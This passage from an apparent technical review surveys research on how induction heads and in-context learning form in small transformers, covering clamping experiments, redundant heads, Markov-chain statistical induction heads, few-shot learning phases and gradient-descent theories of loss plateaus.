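A race between memorising and learning from context also helps to explain a result from *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026). Adding tasks usually leaves less data for each one. When the experimenters held the data per task constant, the models kept retrieving memorised tasks as the number of tasks grew. Otherwise, models of every width tested switched to learning from context, though wider models needed more tasks before they switched.

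The regression experiments don't fit this account as well. Doubling the data from about 7,800 to 15,600 sequences per task moved the model with 16,384 tasks away from ridge regression and the model with 32,768 tasks toward it. Data per task can't explain these opposite responses. Perhaps the model with more tasks would have started memorising much later. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) predicts this in a mathematical model of documents generated from topics. Above a threshold of diversity, the in-context solution comes first and lasts longer when there are more topics, but it eventually disappears. However, when Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller models four times longer, their threshold did not move.

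### Induction or a positional shortcut

If repeats always come at predictable positions, a model can do without both induction and memorised labels by copying from the right place without comparing any tokens. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song et al., 2025) studied sequences in which a trigger token appears twice, and the model must repeat the token that followed its first appearance. Each sequence has $\ell$ filler tokens before the first trigger and $\ell$ more between the answer and the second trigger. With $\ell = 3$, the first trigger is at position 4, the answer at 5 and the second trigger at 9. The rule "at position 9, copy position 5" is then always right in training, but fails if the two stretches of filler differ in length.

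Training strengthens both the positional link and the link that matches tokens. If $\ell$ varies, however, the positional signal splits across many links (9 to 5, 11 to 6, 13 to 7 and so on), while every sequence strengthens the same matching link. Kawata and colleagues compare the strongest positional link with the matching link through the ratio

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\; q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell},$$

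where $q_\ell$ is the share of sequences with filler length $\ell$. Dividing by $\ell$ accounts for the weaker signal in longer sequences, as in Wang and Sato's analysis.

If $\ell$ is always 3, $R$ is 1. If $\ell$ is equally likely to be any number from 3 to 8, $R$ is about 0.27. With several possible triggers, the matching signal splits between them, so the value of $R$ below which induction wins is inversely proportional to the number of triggers. In a small experiment with two triggers, the positional link dominated when $\ell$ was always 3, and the matching link dominated when $\ell$ varied from 3 to 8.

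The proof covers a one-layer model trained with a single large update to each weight matrix. The model gets the previous token as part of its input, so the proof doesn't cover how the previous-token head forms. A three-layer transformer with ordinary training also moved from the shortcut to induction as the lengths became more varied, though less sharply.

The result also matters for measuring induction heads, because a head that always attended 49 places back would get a perfect score on the usual prefix-matching test, where every token recurs 50 places later. Natural text repeats at irregular distances, so language models are unlikely to learn such a head, but small models trained on evenly spaced repeats might learn one.

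### How far the analogy with language goes

The experiment with changing labels is the closest match to ordinary text. "Clara" has different surnames in different documents but usually keeps the same one within a document, so a model can predict the surname from the context but not from memory. Language is also bursty and has a Zipfian distribution. Variation within classes has no direct counterpart among tokens, since the second "Clara" is usually the same token as the first.

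Text differs most from the labelling tasks in how much each strategy can lower the loss. In those tasks, copying and recall often give the same answer to a query, so once one has brought the loss close to zero, the other can barely lower it further. A language model's loss never gets close to zero, and the two strategies help it predict different tokens. The closest artificial equivalent is Reddy's mixture of sequences that only copying could solve and sequences that only recall could solve, and the network trained on it learned both strategies. The trade-off in the simpler tasks is therefore partly a product of their design.

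Copying is also much less reliable in text than in bursty sequences, where the label is always correct. In Aoyama and colleagues' web text, most recurring tokens were followed by a different token the next time. We also can't yet tell whether a text corpus lies above or below a threshold like that of Raventós and colleagues because, as they point out, it is unclear how to divide a corpus into tasks.

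## Isolating the parts of the circuit during training

Changing the data or the architecture affects when induction heads form, but doesn't show which step of the circuit delays learning during the plateau. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) looked for that step in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by giving a small transformer finished parts of the circuit at the start of training and observing how it learned the rest.

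### The task and the drop

Each training sequence has two labelled images, followed by a query image that shows the same character as one of them. With letters for images and digits for labels, a sequence might be A 0 B 1 A, and the right answer is 0. The images come from Omniglot, as in Chan and colleagues' experiments, but the labels change at random from sequence to sequence. Memorising a character's label therefore doesn't help, and the model can solve the task only by copying the label from the sequence.

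The standard setup has 50 characters with one drawing each and five labels, which gives 78,400 different training sequences. The model has two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. A run of a million sequences took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, so the group could repeat training many times.

Accuracy first rises to 50% and stays there for a while. The model gives about equal probability to the two labels in the context, so its loss is about $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and its accuracy is higher than the 20% it would get by guessing among all five labels. The loss then falls suddenly to nearly zero, and accuracy reaches 99.99%. Reddy's networks also went through a stage of guessing among the labels in their context, of which there were eight.

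The model also does well on 100 characters it never saw in training, which shows that it can match new images. It does well on pairs of labels that never occurred together in training too, which tests whether it can copy any label. It has therefore learned a general procedure and not just the training sequences.

Induction heads form in the second layer during the drop. Singh and colleagues measure a head's *induction strength* as its attention from the query to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one.

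### Fixing activations while the model trains

Researchers usually find out what a head does by removing it from a finished model. Barez and colleagues point out that this shows that the finished model needs the head for some ability, but not that the model gained that ability because the head formed.

Singh and colleagues intervened during training instead. A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, such as attention weights. At every training step, the group replaced chosen activations with fixed values and trained the rest of the model as usual. They call this *clamping*, and the general approach "artificial optogenetics", after a technique neuroscientists use to switch chosen neurons on and off with light.

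Fixing weights gave misleading results, though it would be simpler. A previous-token head can write its record of the previous token into many directions of the residual stream, and the random starting weights determine which ones it uses. A new model given the finished first layer of another learned its second layer much faster if both models had started from the same random weights. Learning speed therefore depended on where the first layer came from, as well as on what it did.

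The software runs the model twice on each sequence to supply a perfect previous-token step. In the first run, the second layer receives A A 0 B A in place of A 0 B 1 A, so each label's position holds the image that came before it. The software saves the resulting attention pattern. In the second run, the second layer uses this pattern but copies from the original sequence.

### Five computations, three subcircuits

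Singh and colleagues divide the induction circuit into five steps. Step 3 has separate parts because the induction head must read its query, key and value from the right directions of the residual stream.

| Step | Computation | Subcircuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A first-layer head attends to the previous token | A (previous token) |
| 2 | That head copies the token forward | A |
| 3, query and key | The induction head reads the current token and the record of the previous token | B (match) |
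| 4 | It attends where the two agree | B |
| 3, value | It reads the token to be copied | C (copy) |
| 5 | It turns that token into a prediction | C |

The grouping in the last column comes from the clamping experiments, which used only one second-layer head, the strongest. The durations below are rough, in training sequences. (The paper's text calls them iterations, but its plots count sequences.)

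| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | What the loss does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A, B and C | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 |
| Step 1 | Step 2, B and C | Almost the same |
| A | B and C | A much sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 |
| C | A and B | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 |
| A and C | B | Close to a smooth exponential fall |
| A and B | C | A smooth exponential fall |

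When the loss falls exponentially, it drops fastest at the beginning and then slows steadily, with no plateau. Only the last two runs come close to this, and in each the model has just one subcircuit to learn. Whenever two or more remain, the loss still drops suddenly.

Perfect attention to the previous token makes little difference by itself, although researchers often track that pattern as a sign that the circuit is forming. Giving every first-layer head this pattern severely slowed learning, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying. The importance of copying was the new finding, since earlier accounts had concentrated on how the head finds the right position and treated copying as the easy part.

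None of these runs leaves only subcircuit A to be learned, so the evidence that A would also improve smoothly is indirect. Clamping A also makes the computation in the second layer slightly easier, because it keeps the record of the previous token separate from the current token instead of adding them together. This may account for some of the speed-up.

Other small experiments support the division into three parts. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* did roughly the reverse of clamping, letting training change only three numbers in a simplified two-layer transformer. These set the strength of previous-token attention, matching, and outputting the retrieved label. The loss followed almost the same curve as in the full model, but slightly earlier. In the task studied by *Beyond Induction Heads*, a model that started with its final circuit reached 100% accuracy in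 a single step. This fits Baherwani and colleagues' result that a bonus for attending to the right positions nearly removed the plateau.

### Gradual parts and a sudden whole

The idea for these experiments came from a toy model in which three learned quantities are multiplied together. Its loss plateaus and then drops suddenly, but it falls smoothly if two of the three quantities start at their final values. Singh and colleagues conclude that the sudden drop in the transformer's loss probably has the same cause, with several subcircuits that would each improve smoothly if the others were already in place.

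The subcircuits can still improve suddenly in an ordinary training run. The group tested copying at successive checkpoints of an ordinary run by giving the induction head perfect attention and measuring the remaining loss. By this measure, copying also improved suddenly. When the head had perfect attention *throughout* training, copying improved smoothly from the start. A likely explanation is that an ordinary model gains little from better copying until the head attends to the right label. Clamping throughout training can therefore distinguish a subcircuit that is slow to learn from one whose learning depends on another subcircuit, which measurements at checkpoints can't do.

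These experiments suggest that the sudden drop comes from the dependence between steps within a circuit. Barez and colleagues instead attribute it to the combined effect of many heads. But the sum of gradual improvements is itself gradual, and the plateau and drop also appeared when the model had only one working head in the second layer.

In another test, the group supplied an imperfect match by fixing one head's attention at, for example, 70% on the correct label and 30% on the wrong one. As they made the attention less accurate, the smooth fall in loss slowed, and eventually the plateau and drop returned. So the loss curve can range from gradual to sudden, depending on how much of the circuit already works.

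When the head attended only to the wrong label, learning was smooth again. The model copied both labels from the context and then subtracted the one the head attended to. The head's role is similar to that of the heads with negative copying scores that Olsson and colleagues found in large models.

### Why several induction heads form

All eight second-layer heads developed some induction behaviour. Removing the strongest, Head 3, from the finished model reduced accuracy to about 98%, and removing any other single head barely affected it. The other seven heads still contributed. When Singh and colleagues removed all the heads except one, accuracy was about 98% with only Head 3 and 75% with only Head 2. Together, the seven weaker heads could make up for the removal of Head 3, and the model's loss fell each time the researchers restored another head.

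The model needed only one working head in its second layer to learn the task, but extra heads made training faster. When the group trained models with a single working head in that layer, each of the eight heads learned the task almost perfectly, but later than the full model did. With Head 3 and any one other head, learning was nearly as fast as with all eight.

This helps to explain why redundant heads form even though nothing in the training set-up specifically rewards redundancy. (The group didn't use dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages backups.) Until the loss reaches zero, any head that can reduce it further will tend to get stronger, and nothing removes the weaker heads once the strongest can solve almost the whole task.

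Baherwani and colleagues' proposal that heads search independently can't fully explain why the full model trains faster, because even the fastest head learned more slowly alone than in the full model. Head 1 was the third slowest to learn alone but the second to emerge in the full model, so the heads also affect each other's learning.

Perhaps later heads learn to correct the mistakes of earlier ones. The evidence for this is mixed:

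- Head 3 alone got 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences wrong. Other heads generally did worse than usual on those sequences, which suggests that the sequences were simply harder.
- With perfect attention, Head 3 made relatively more copying mistakes on two of the five labels. Heads 1 and 5, which formed later, made almost none on those two.

Singh and colleagues leave the question open.

Heads that look redundant on a simple task may also do different things on real text. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined two induction heads in the same layer of GPT-2 Small. One seemed to specialise in repeats where at least two preceding tokens match, and the other in shorter matches. This finding is based on manual inspection of the ten features most strongly linked to each head. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that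 some induction heads in larger models change function later in training.

Extra heads can also do harm. In the simplified one-layer model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), redundant heads add random error that persists unless the attention function suppresses them. According to the paper, redundant parts become harmless in the limit in another simplified task, regression from examples in the context.

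### Connections between the layers

The model in the image task has three previous-token heads, and the sets of induction heads they support overlap. One supports three of the strongest induction heads, another supports two, and the third supports only Head 3, which the other two also support. The best single pair, with one head from each layer, reached 90% accuracy when the information that the second layer copies was left unchanged.

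The group also removed the first-layer heads and then restored either the second layer's attention or the values it copies, which showed what the first-layer heads contribute.

| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with attention restored | Accuracy with values restored |
|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The previous-token heads matter almost entirely because they affect where the second layer attends. The usual two-head picture of the circuit leaves out the contribution of the other five heads, which affect what that layer copies.

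With more layers, possible circuits can interfere with each other. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* trained three-layer transformers with one head per layer, where any two layers can form an induction circuit. The random starting weights determined which circuit formed. The circuits in layers 1 and 2 and in layers 1 and 3 can share a previous-token head in layer 1, and the outcome shifted gradually from one to the other as the starting weights changed. Both compete with the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which uses the same layers for different jobs, and a small change in the starting weights could switch the outcome between that circuit and either of the others. A larger starting weight in one circuit didn't always make that circuit more likely to form, because it could also weaken a second circuit that was competing with a third.

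### How classes and labels change the timing

Singh and colleagues then increased the number of characters or the number of labels. Both changes delayed the drop, but they slowed different subcircuits.

| Change to the data | Match, learned alone | Copy, learned alone |
|---|---|---|
| More characters | Slower | About the same |
| More labels | About the same | Much slower |

This makes sense, because matching has to distinguish more characters and copying has to reproduce more labels. When the group supplied only the previous-token step and the model learned matching and copying together, both changes slowed learning, so studying the induction head only as a whole would have hidden the difference.

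Having more classes favoured copying in the experiments of Chan and colleagues and of Reddy, probably because it slowed memorising. Here memorising doesn't help, so more classes only make matching harder.

The group suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder. They haven't tested this. Aoyama and colleagues found that vocabulary size also changes how often pairs of tokens repeat, so either effect could cause a delay in a language model.

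### How far the results extend

The group repeated the experiments from five random starting points, and the main clamping results held. The effect of adding labels was less consistent, and in some runs training with 15 labels took no longer than with 10.

The task is much simpler than predicting text. The context always contains exactly one correct answer, all sequences have the same length, and the model trains only on its final prediction. Copying the right label solves the task almost completely, so the drop removes nearly all the loss. In a language model, the same event is only a small bump in the loss curve. The 50% plateau also depends on the task, since it comes from having exactly two labels in the context.

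Clamping is harder to apply to language models. Each step takes about three times as much compute as a measurement on a saved checkpoint, although the group expect to offset some of this because models with clamped parts learn faster. More basically, clamping requires knowing what perfect activations would be. In the image task, the correct label's position is always known, but for most words in a text there is no single position a head should attend to.

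Researchers have also intervened in more realistic training by changing how much different tokens count in the loss. *Patterning* (2026) almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming by giving less weight to tokens linked to induction. Giving those tokens more weight made the heads form sooner and become stronger. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) used a similar method to suppress copying throughout training in models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. These interventions affect induction as a whole, so we can't tell from them whether the previous-token, match and copy subcircuits hold each other back in a large model as they do in the small one.

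## Stages of learning on Markov chains and few-shot tasks

In text, unlike in Singh and colleagues' image task, the same word is often followed by different words within one document, and the best prediction weighs each by how often it has followed. Artificial sequences with random statistics reproduce this situation. Models trained on these sequences pass through several plateaus, each matching an identifiable partial solution.

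### Estimating a table from the context

In a Markov chain of order 1, a table with one row for each current symbol lists the probabilities for the next one. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, generated every training sequence from a new table, drawing each row uniformly at random from all possible rows. The model must therefore estimate the table from the sequence itself. (*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) lists the unlimited supply of data as a limitation of the study, and with a fixed set of tables a model could memorise them instead.)

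Suppose there are three symbols and the sequence so far is

$$a\;b\;c\;a\;b\;a\;c\;a\;b\;a$$

A model could predict the next symbol in three ways:

| Strategy | Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Symbol counts | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Pair counts | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

Symbol counts, also called unigram statistics, use the five a's, three b's and two c's in the sequence. Pair counts, or bigram statistics, use only what came after the four earlier a's, which was b three times and c once. When all rows are equally likely in advance, the best estimate adds one to each count:

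$$P(\text{next}=j \mid \text{current}=a) = \frac{c_{aj}+1}{N_a+3},$$

where $c_{aj}$ is the number of times $j$ came after $a$, and $N_a$ is the total number of observed successors of $a$. For b this gives 4/7. The added ones keep the model from ruling out a second a in a row after only four observations.

An induction head can compute pair counts if it spreads its attention evenly over every position that follows an earlier a. It then copies b with weight 3/4 and c with weight 1/4, which is the pair estimate without the added ones. Edelman and colleagues call this a *statistical induction head*.

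### Uniform, then symbols, then pairs

The group trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences of 100 symbols, mostly with two or three different symbols. At first the models gave every symbol equal probability. The loss then fell quickly to the level reached by predicting from symbol counts, stayed near it for a long time, and fell quickly again almost to the best possible value. During the plateau, the models' predictions were closer to those based on symbol counts than to those based on pair counts, and this reversed at the second drop. By the end, the attention patterns were those of an induction circuit.

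Ten runs with different random seeds all went through these stages, although the second drop came at different times. One-layer models never did noticeably better than predicting from symbol counts, even after eight times as much training.

If a model copies symbols correctly but spreads its attention evenly over the whole context, it predicts each symbol in proportion to its count. The middle stage therefore looks similar to the stage in the tasks of Reddy and of Singh and colleagues where the network guesses among the labels in its context. In both cases, the model probably learns to copy before it learns where to attend.

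Edelman and colleagues also tried sequences in which the next symbol depends on the last *two*. Transformers with three heads per layer went through four stages: uniform guesses, then predictions based on symbol counts, pair counts and finally triple counts. Models with a single head per layer did no better than predictions based on pair counts.

### Does the simpler solution cause the delay?

To find out, the group changed the training chains but always tested on the original ones. They used two symbols and varied the chains between two extremes. At one extreme, the next symbol didn't depend on the current one, so predicting from symbol counts was the best possible strategy. At the other, both symbols were equally common in the long run, so predicting from symbol counts was no better than a uniform guess. Models learned much faster, without the long plateau, when symbol counts carried little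 information.

The size of the possible gains may explain this. For two symbols and long sequences, knowing the original transition tables exactly lowers the loss by about 0.21 nats compared with a uniform guess. Symbol counts alone achieve about 0.13 of this, so pair counts can add only 0.08. If both symbols are equally common in every chain, symbol counts give no improvement and pair counts give the full 0.19. The total gain is about the same in both cases, but when symbol frequencies vary between chains, symbol counts already achieve more than half of it, which weakens the training pressure toward using pair counts.

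This seems to conflict with Reddy's finding that networks didn't reliably learn to copy once guessing among the context labels stopped helping. But Reddy's change removed the early gain and left the gain from the last step, exact copying, unchanged, while Edelman and colleagues' change more than doubled the gain from the last step in their task, using pair counts. A partial solution might therefore help or hinder, depending on how much it leaves to learn.

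Edelman and colleagues first wrote that the simpler solution "may delay" the better one, but they dropped the "may" in the abstract of a later workshop version of *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. Their experiment supports a delay in these small models, but changing the chains affects more than how useful symbol counts are, so the firmer wording is slightly stronger than the evidence supports.

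### How the two layers depend on each other

The group analysed a simplified model with no softmax. When the current symbol is at position $p$, the model's score for symbol $i$ is

$$f_i = \sum_{t \le p,\; x_t = i}\;\sum_{d \ge 0} v_d\, W_{x_p,\,x_{t-d}}.$$

The number $v_d$ is the weight on the symbol $d$ places back, and these weights correspond to the first layer. The table $W$ corresponds to the second layer and sets how strongly the current symbol matches an earlier one. If $v_1 = 1$, all other $v_d$ are 0 and $W$ is the identity matrix, each earlier position $i$ adds one to the score when the symbol before it equals the current symbol, which gives pair counts. If only $v_0$ is 1 and every entry of $W$ is 1, each earlier position adds one whatever the symbols are, which gives symbol counts.

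Suppose all entries start out equal. With two symbols, the first training step raises the diagonal entries of $W$ about four times as much as the others, which is the right direction. The first layer gets almost no useful signal from this step, because the change in $v_d$ is roughly proportional to $(t-d)(t-d+1)/2$ in a sequence of length $t$. For $t = 100$, that is 5,050 for the current symbol ($d=0$) and 4,950 for the previous one ($d=1$), so the two weights change by nearly the same amount. $v_1$ becomes the largest only in the next step, once $W$ is more diagonal.

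The first layer can't learn which position to attend to until the second layer has started to match symbols. If $W$ changes slowly, the model temporarily uses the symbol-count solution, with a nearly uniform $W$ and a first layer that favours $d = 0$.

The analysis also predicts that the second step strengthens every odd distance (one, three, five places back), although only the first is useful. Edelman and colleagues saw this pattern in real transformers shortly before the second drop. This is good evidence that the simplified model captures part of the real process, because the pattern would otherwise be unexpected. However, the simplified model spent little or no time on the symbol-count plateau, and the evidence that the second layer learns first was less clear in transformers. The group's proof that two steps are enough to reach pair counts also requires specially chosen chains in the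 second step.

### Stored pairs first, the induction head later

When each Markov sequence has a new transition table, the model can only learn its patterns from the context. Text also has patterns that hold everywhere, such as "u" coming after "q". Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) combined both kinds of pattern in *Birth of a Transformer*. They estimated the probability of each character given the previous one from a small collection of Shakespeare, and used these probabilities to generate sequences of 256 characters. The exceptions were a few *trigger* characters, each of which had a single successor chosen at random for each sequence. For example, "q" might always follow "a" in one sequence, and "m" might always follow it in the next.

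A two-layer transformer predicted the character after a repeated trigger with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in all sequences, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%. Training on varying triggers produced an induction head that worked for any repeated character. With fixed triggers, the head had memorized the triggers and attended only to the characters that followed them.

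To see which weights learned what, the group simplified the model further and froze its embeddings at random values. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a weight matrix can store pairs of them as

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^{\top}, \qquad v_j^{\top} W u_i \approx \alpha_{ij}.$$

The product on the right measures how strongly the matrix links input $i$ to output $j$. Bietti and colleagues could therefore check what share of the links needed for an induction circuit were in place at each point in training.

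The model learned the global pairs first. Predicting them requires only the current character, which is available directly in the residual stream, while the attention heads initially added little but noise. The induction circuit took longer to form. Its three trained matrices became useful in sequence, starting with the one nearest the output.

Suppose "a" is at position 127, "q" at 128, and the model must predict "q" after the second "a" at position 256.

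1. **Output matrix of the second layer.** Attention starts out nearly even, so the head's output is an average of all the characters so far. "q" is certain to be in that average, while other characters are no more likely to be there than usual. Over many sequences, this is enough for training to link each character in the average to a prediction of the same character. Accuracy stays close to chance because the average contains so many others.
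2. **Attention in the second layer.** Attending more to position 128 now raises the logit of "q", so training strengthens whatever distinguishes that position. The first layer still averages everything up to each position, so "a" has a weight of 1/128, or 0.0078, in the record at position 128. Its average weight over all 256 positions is about 0.0028. The difference is enough for training to link the current "a" with records that contain "a".
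3. **Attention in the first layer.** A cleaner record of "a" at position 128 now makes the match stronger, so training shifts first-layer attention toward the previous character.

Freezing experiments support this order. The output matrix learned the right links even with both attention matrices frozen, but the attention matrices learned nothing while the output matrix was frozen. The second layer's attention learned more easily with the first layer frozen than the first layer's did with the second frozen, though training them together worked best. The theorem that Wang and Sato started from follows the same order. It shows that one training step per matrix can produce the circuit in a simplified setting with unlimited data and a single trigger.

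In Singh and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, copying improved suddenly when they tested it at checkpoints. The results may differ because the experiments measured copying in different ways. The links in an output matrix can point to the right character well before they are strong enough to lower the loss much.

Different changes to the data also affected different parts of the circuit. Fewer or rarer triggers slowed learning, apparently because the output matrix had fewer useful examples to learn from. Varying the triggers slowed it too, apparently because the attention matrices had more characters to match.

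### Why training stalls at partial solutions

The plateaus in Edelman and colleagues' experiments lie close to the losses of simpler counting strategies. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, give a reason why training should slow down at those points in particular. The gradient of the loss for a weight $\theta$ is an average over sequences $x$ of

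$$\sum_i \bigl(\hat p_i(x) - p_i(x)\bigr)\,\frac{\partial \ln \hat p_i(x)}{\partial \theta},$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the model's probability for symbol $i$ and $p_i$ is the true one. Each term is a prediction error multiplied by the effect of the weight on the prediction.

Suppose a model uses pair counts on sequences that need triple counts. If b follows "ba" 90% of the time and "ca" 30% of the time, and these two contexts are equally common, the model predicts b with 60% probability after any "a". That is 0.3 too low after "ba" and 0.3 too high after "ca". Because the prediction doesn't depend on the symbol two places back, a small change in any weight has the same effect on it in both cases. The two contributions to the gradient therefore cancel, even though the model is wrong in both cases.

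In Varre and colleagues' construction, the head that should look two places back has an output of zero, and the second layer does not use that head. Changing only one of these does not improve the prediction. Singh and colleagues found the same kind of dependence between parts of the induction circuit.

The gradient vanishes only in the limit of infinitely long sequences and large weights, so Varre and colleagues call these solutions *near-stationary*. They trained a two-layer model on sequences of 32 symbols, with five possible symbols and each next symbol depending on the last two. Each of the 25 possible pairs occurs only about once per sequence, which is very far from the limit, yet the loss still had clear plateaus. The two first-layer heads attended evenly at first, then both attended to the previous symbol, and finally one of them moved to the symbol two places back.

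The result describes points in weight space, but it doesn't show that training must pass near them or how long it will stay. Varre and colleagues suggest that the model eventually escapes these points through the curvature of the loss or the randomness of training, but they leave the analysis to future work. It is also unclear exactly what a transformer computes on a plateau when its sequences are short.

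### When the answer isn't in the context

A prompt with a few solved examples often doesn't contain the answer. After "Japan: Tokyo, Egypt: Cairo, France:", the model must infer from the examples that the task is to name capitals, then recall the capital of France from its weights. After "Japan: Japanese, Egypt: Arabic, France:", the right answer is "French".

*Beyond Induction Heads* builds a small version of this by extending Reddy's labelling task. It uses three tasks, each with its own fixed assignment of labels to 64 classes. Each sequence contains four labelled items from one task and a query whose answer need not appear in the context. During training, a two-layer transformer with one head per layer went through three phases, with a jump in accuracy between them.

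| Phase | Accuracy | Where the first layer attends | Where the second layer attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | The query itself | The query itself |
| 2 | About 75% | From the query to the labels | The query itself |
| 3 | 100% | From each label to its item | From the query to the labels |

In phase 1 the model doesn't use the context. It outputs one of the query's three possible labels, which it has memorized, so it is right about a third of the time. In phase 3 the first layer attaches each item to its label, as a previous-token head does, and the second layer uses these pairs to identify the task.

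Phase 2 is less obvious, because the model uses the labels without knowing which items they belong to. The group explained it with a simpler version that has two tasks and gives every class its own label. If one of the query's two possible labels already appears in the context, it belongs to another item and can't be the answer. With $K$ classes and four examples, this happens with probability $4/(K-1)$, so the best accuracy from labels alone is

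$$\frac{4}{K-1} + \frac12\Bigl(1-\frac{4}{K-1}\Bigr).$$

The formula gives 79% for 8 classes and 56% for 32, and models restricted to this circuit matched it closely. Since labels alone help less as the number of classes grows, phase 2 should disappear when there are many classes. In the three-task version, models with 128 or more classes did go straight from phase 1 to phase 3.

The phase 2 circuit still works if the labels in the context are shuffled. The group suggest that similar circuits might explain why language models lose little accuracy when the example labels in a prompt are random, as Min and colleagues found in 2022.

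### One phase change or several

Training had one phase in the one-task version and three with two or more tasks. Some of these phases disappeared when the data made the corresponding partial solution useless or hard to learn. The number of sudden changes therefore seems to depend on how many partial solutions are useful for the data. An induction circuit can be one of these partial solutions. For example, on sequences that require triple counts, a model already has working statistical induction heads on its last plateau.

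Abrupt changes inside a model can also occur when its accuracy curve is smooth. When the group gave their model two heads per layer, the steps in accuracy largely disappeared. One head specialised in recalling labels from the query alone, while the other eventually formed the full circuit, and its attention pattern still changed abruptly along the way. The opposite also happens, when heads form gradually but behaviour changes sharply, so the shape of a loss curve is weak evidence of how suddenly a model's parts change.

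This suggests another explanation for the single bump in language models. Induction affects enough predictions to show in the average loss, but the steps before and after it may affect too few. Varre and colleagues cite a sign that real text also involves a longer sequence of steps. In 2024, Nguyen found that language models follow simple statistics of short phrases early in training and more complex ones later.

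There is less evidence for the few-shot circuits in language models. In GPT2-XL, a fully trained 48-layer model, attention from example labels to their own text was strongest in early layers, and attention from the query to the labels was stronger in later ones. This matches the order of the layers in phase 3, but we can't tell from a fully trained model whether its circuits formed in phases.

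## Gradient-descent theories of the sudden drop

Varre and colleagues explain where training slows down, but not how long it stays there or why the loss then falls so fast. Several groups have tried to answer both questions by simplifying the model until they could solve the equations of gradient descent. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would lower the loss at that moment, so a weight that can't help yet barely moves. (Other theories ignore the path of training and ask which solution is most probable.)

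### Two strengths that need each other

The smallest model with a plateau and a drop has two numbers, $a$ and $b$, which affect the loss only through their product $w = ab$:

$$L = \tfrac12\,(1-w)^2.$$

We can think of $a$ as the strength of the previous-token head and $b$ as the strength of the induction head's matching, since neither helps without the other. If the steps are very small, gradient descent follows

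$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(1-ab).$$

The speed at which $a$ grows is proportional to $b$, and the reverse. At $a=b=0$ both speeds are zero and training never starts, although the loss would fall if both numbers grew together. A point like this, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions, is a saddle point. If $a$ and $b$ start out equal they stay equal, and the product follows

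$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2w\,(1-w).$$

While $w$ is small, it doubles about every 0.35 time units. Growing from 0.0001 to 0.0002 takes almost as long as growing from 0.05 to 0.1, but only the later doubling noticeably lowers the loss. Starting at 0.0001, $w$ needs 3.5 units to reach 0.1, and by then the loss has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.41. $w$ passes 0.5 at 4.6 units and 0.9 at 5.7 units, when the loss is 0.005. The rise from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore takes 2.2 units. If $w$ starts a hundred times lower, it reaches 0.5 at 6.9 units instead of 4.6, but the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 still takes 2.2.

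The drop looks sudden because of the long wait before it, not because the rise is unusually fast. If the model learned $w$ directly as one number, the rise from 10% to 90% would also take 2.2 units, but it would begin almost immediately.

The wait also disappears if one of the two numbers starts out large. If $a$ starts at 1 and $b$ near 0, the product reaches one half after about 0.6 units of time. Similarly, the plateau in Singh and colleagues' image task nearly vanished when they supplied all but one of the subcircuits.

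Real networks don't start with weights as small as 0.01, so it may seem odd to apply this model to them. But in a network each factor is a direction in a space with many dimensions. Suppose the model has to learn the matrix $uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ have length 1, and represents it as $xy^\top$. With the squared error as the loss, the vector $x$ changes as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = u\,(v\cdot y) - x\,|y|^2.$$

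The first term pulls $x$ toward $u$ in proportion to how well $y$ lines up with $v$. The second term shrinks $x$ as a whole. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and a given direction is typically about 0.03, so weights of ordinary size still start out small in the direction that matters. The loss falls a little as the useless parts of $x$ and $y$ shrink, then plateaus, then drops.

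### What a third factor changes

With three numbers and the loss $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$, each number changes at a rate proportional to the product of the other two. If all three start equal, $a$ grows at a rate of about $a^2$ while it is small. Starting from values ten times smaller therefore makes the wait ten times longer, whereas with two factors it adds only 2.3 units of time.

| Starting value of each factor | One factor | Two factors | Three factors |
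|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 4.6 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 0.7 | 6.9 | 999 |
| *Time from 10% to 90%* | *2.2* | *2.2* | *2.0* |

The first three rows give the time until the product reaches one half. Adding factors lengthens the plateau but barely changes the rise, so the drop looks sharper by comparison in a model with more interdependent parts.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, prove a similar rule for feedforward networks, which have no attention. Suppose the first $r$ layers start with weights of size $\varepsilon$ and the others with ordinary-sized weights. The time to leave the plateau doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$ if $r=1$, grows as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ if $r=2$, and grows as $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ if $r$ is 3 or more. The total number of layers changes only the constants. This time is also inversely proportional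 to the strength of the direct correlation between inputs and targets, which must not be zero.

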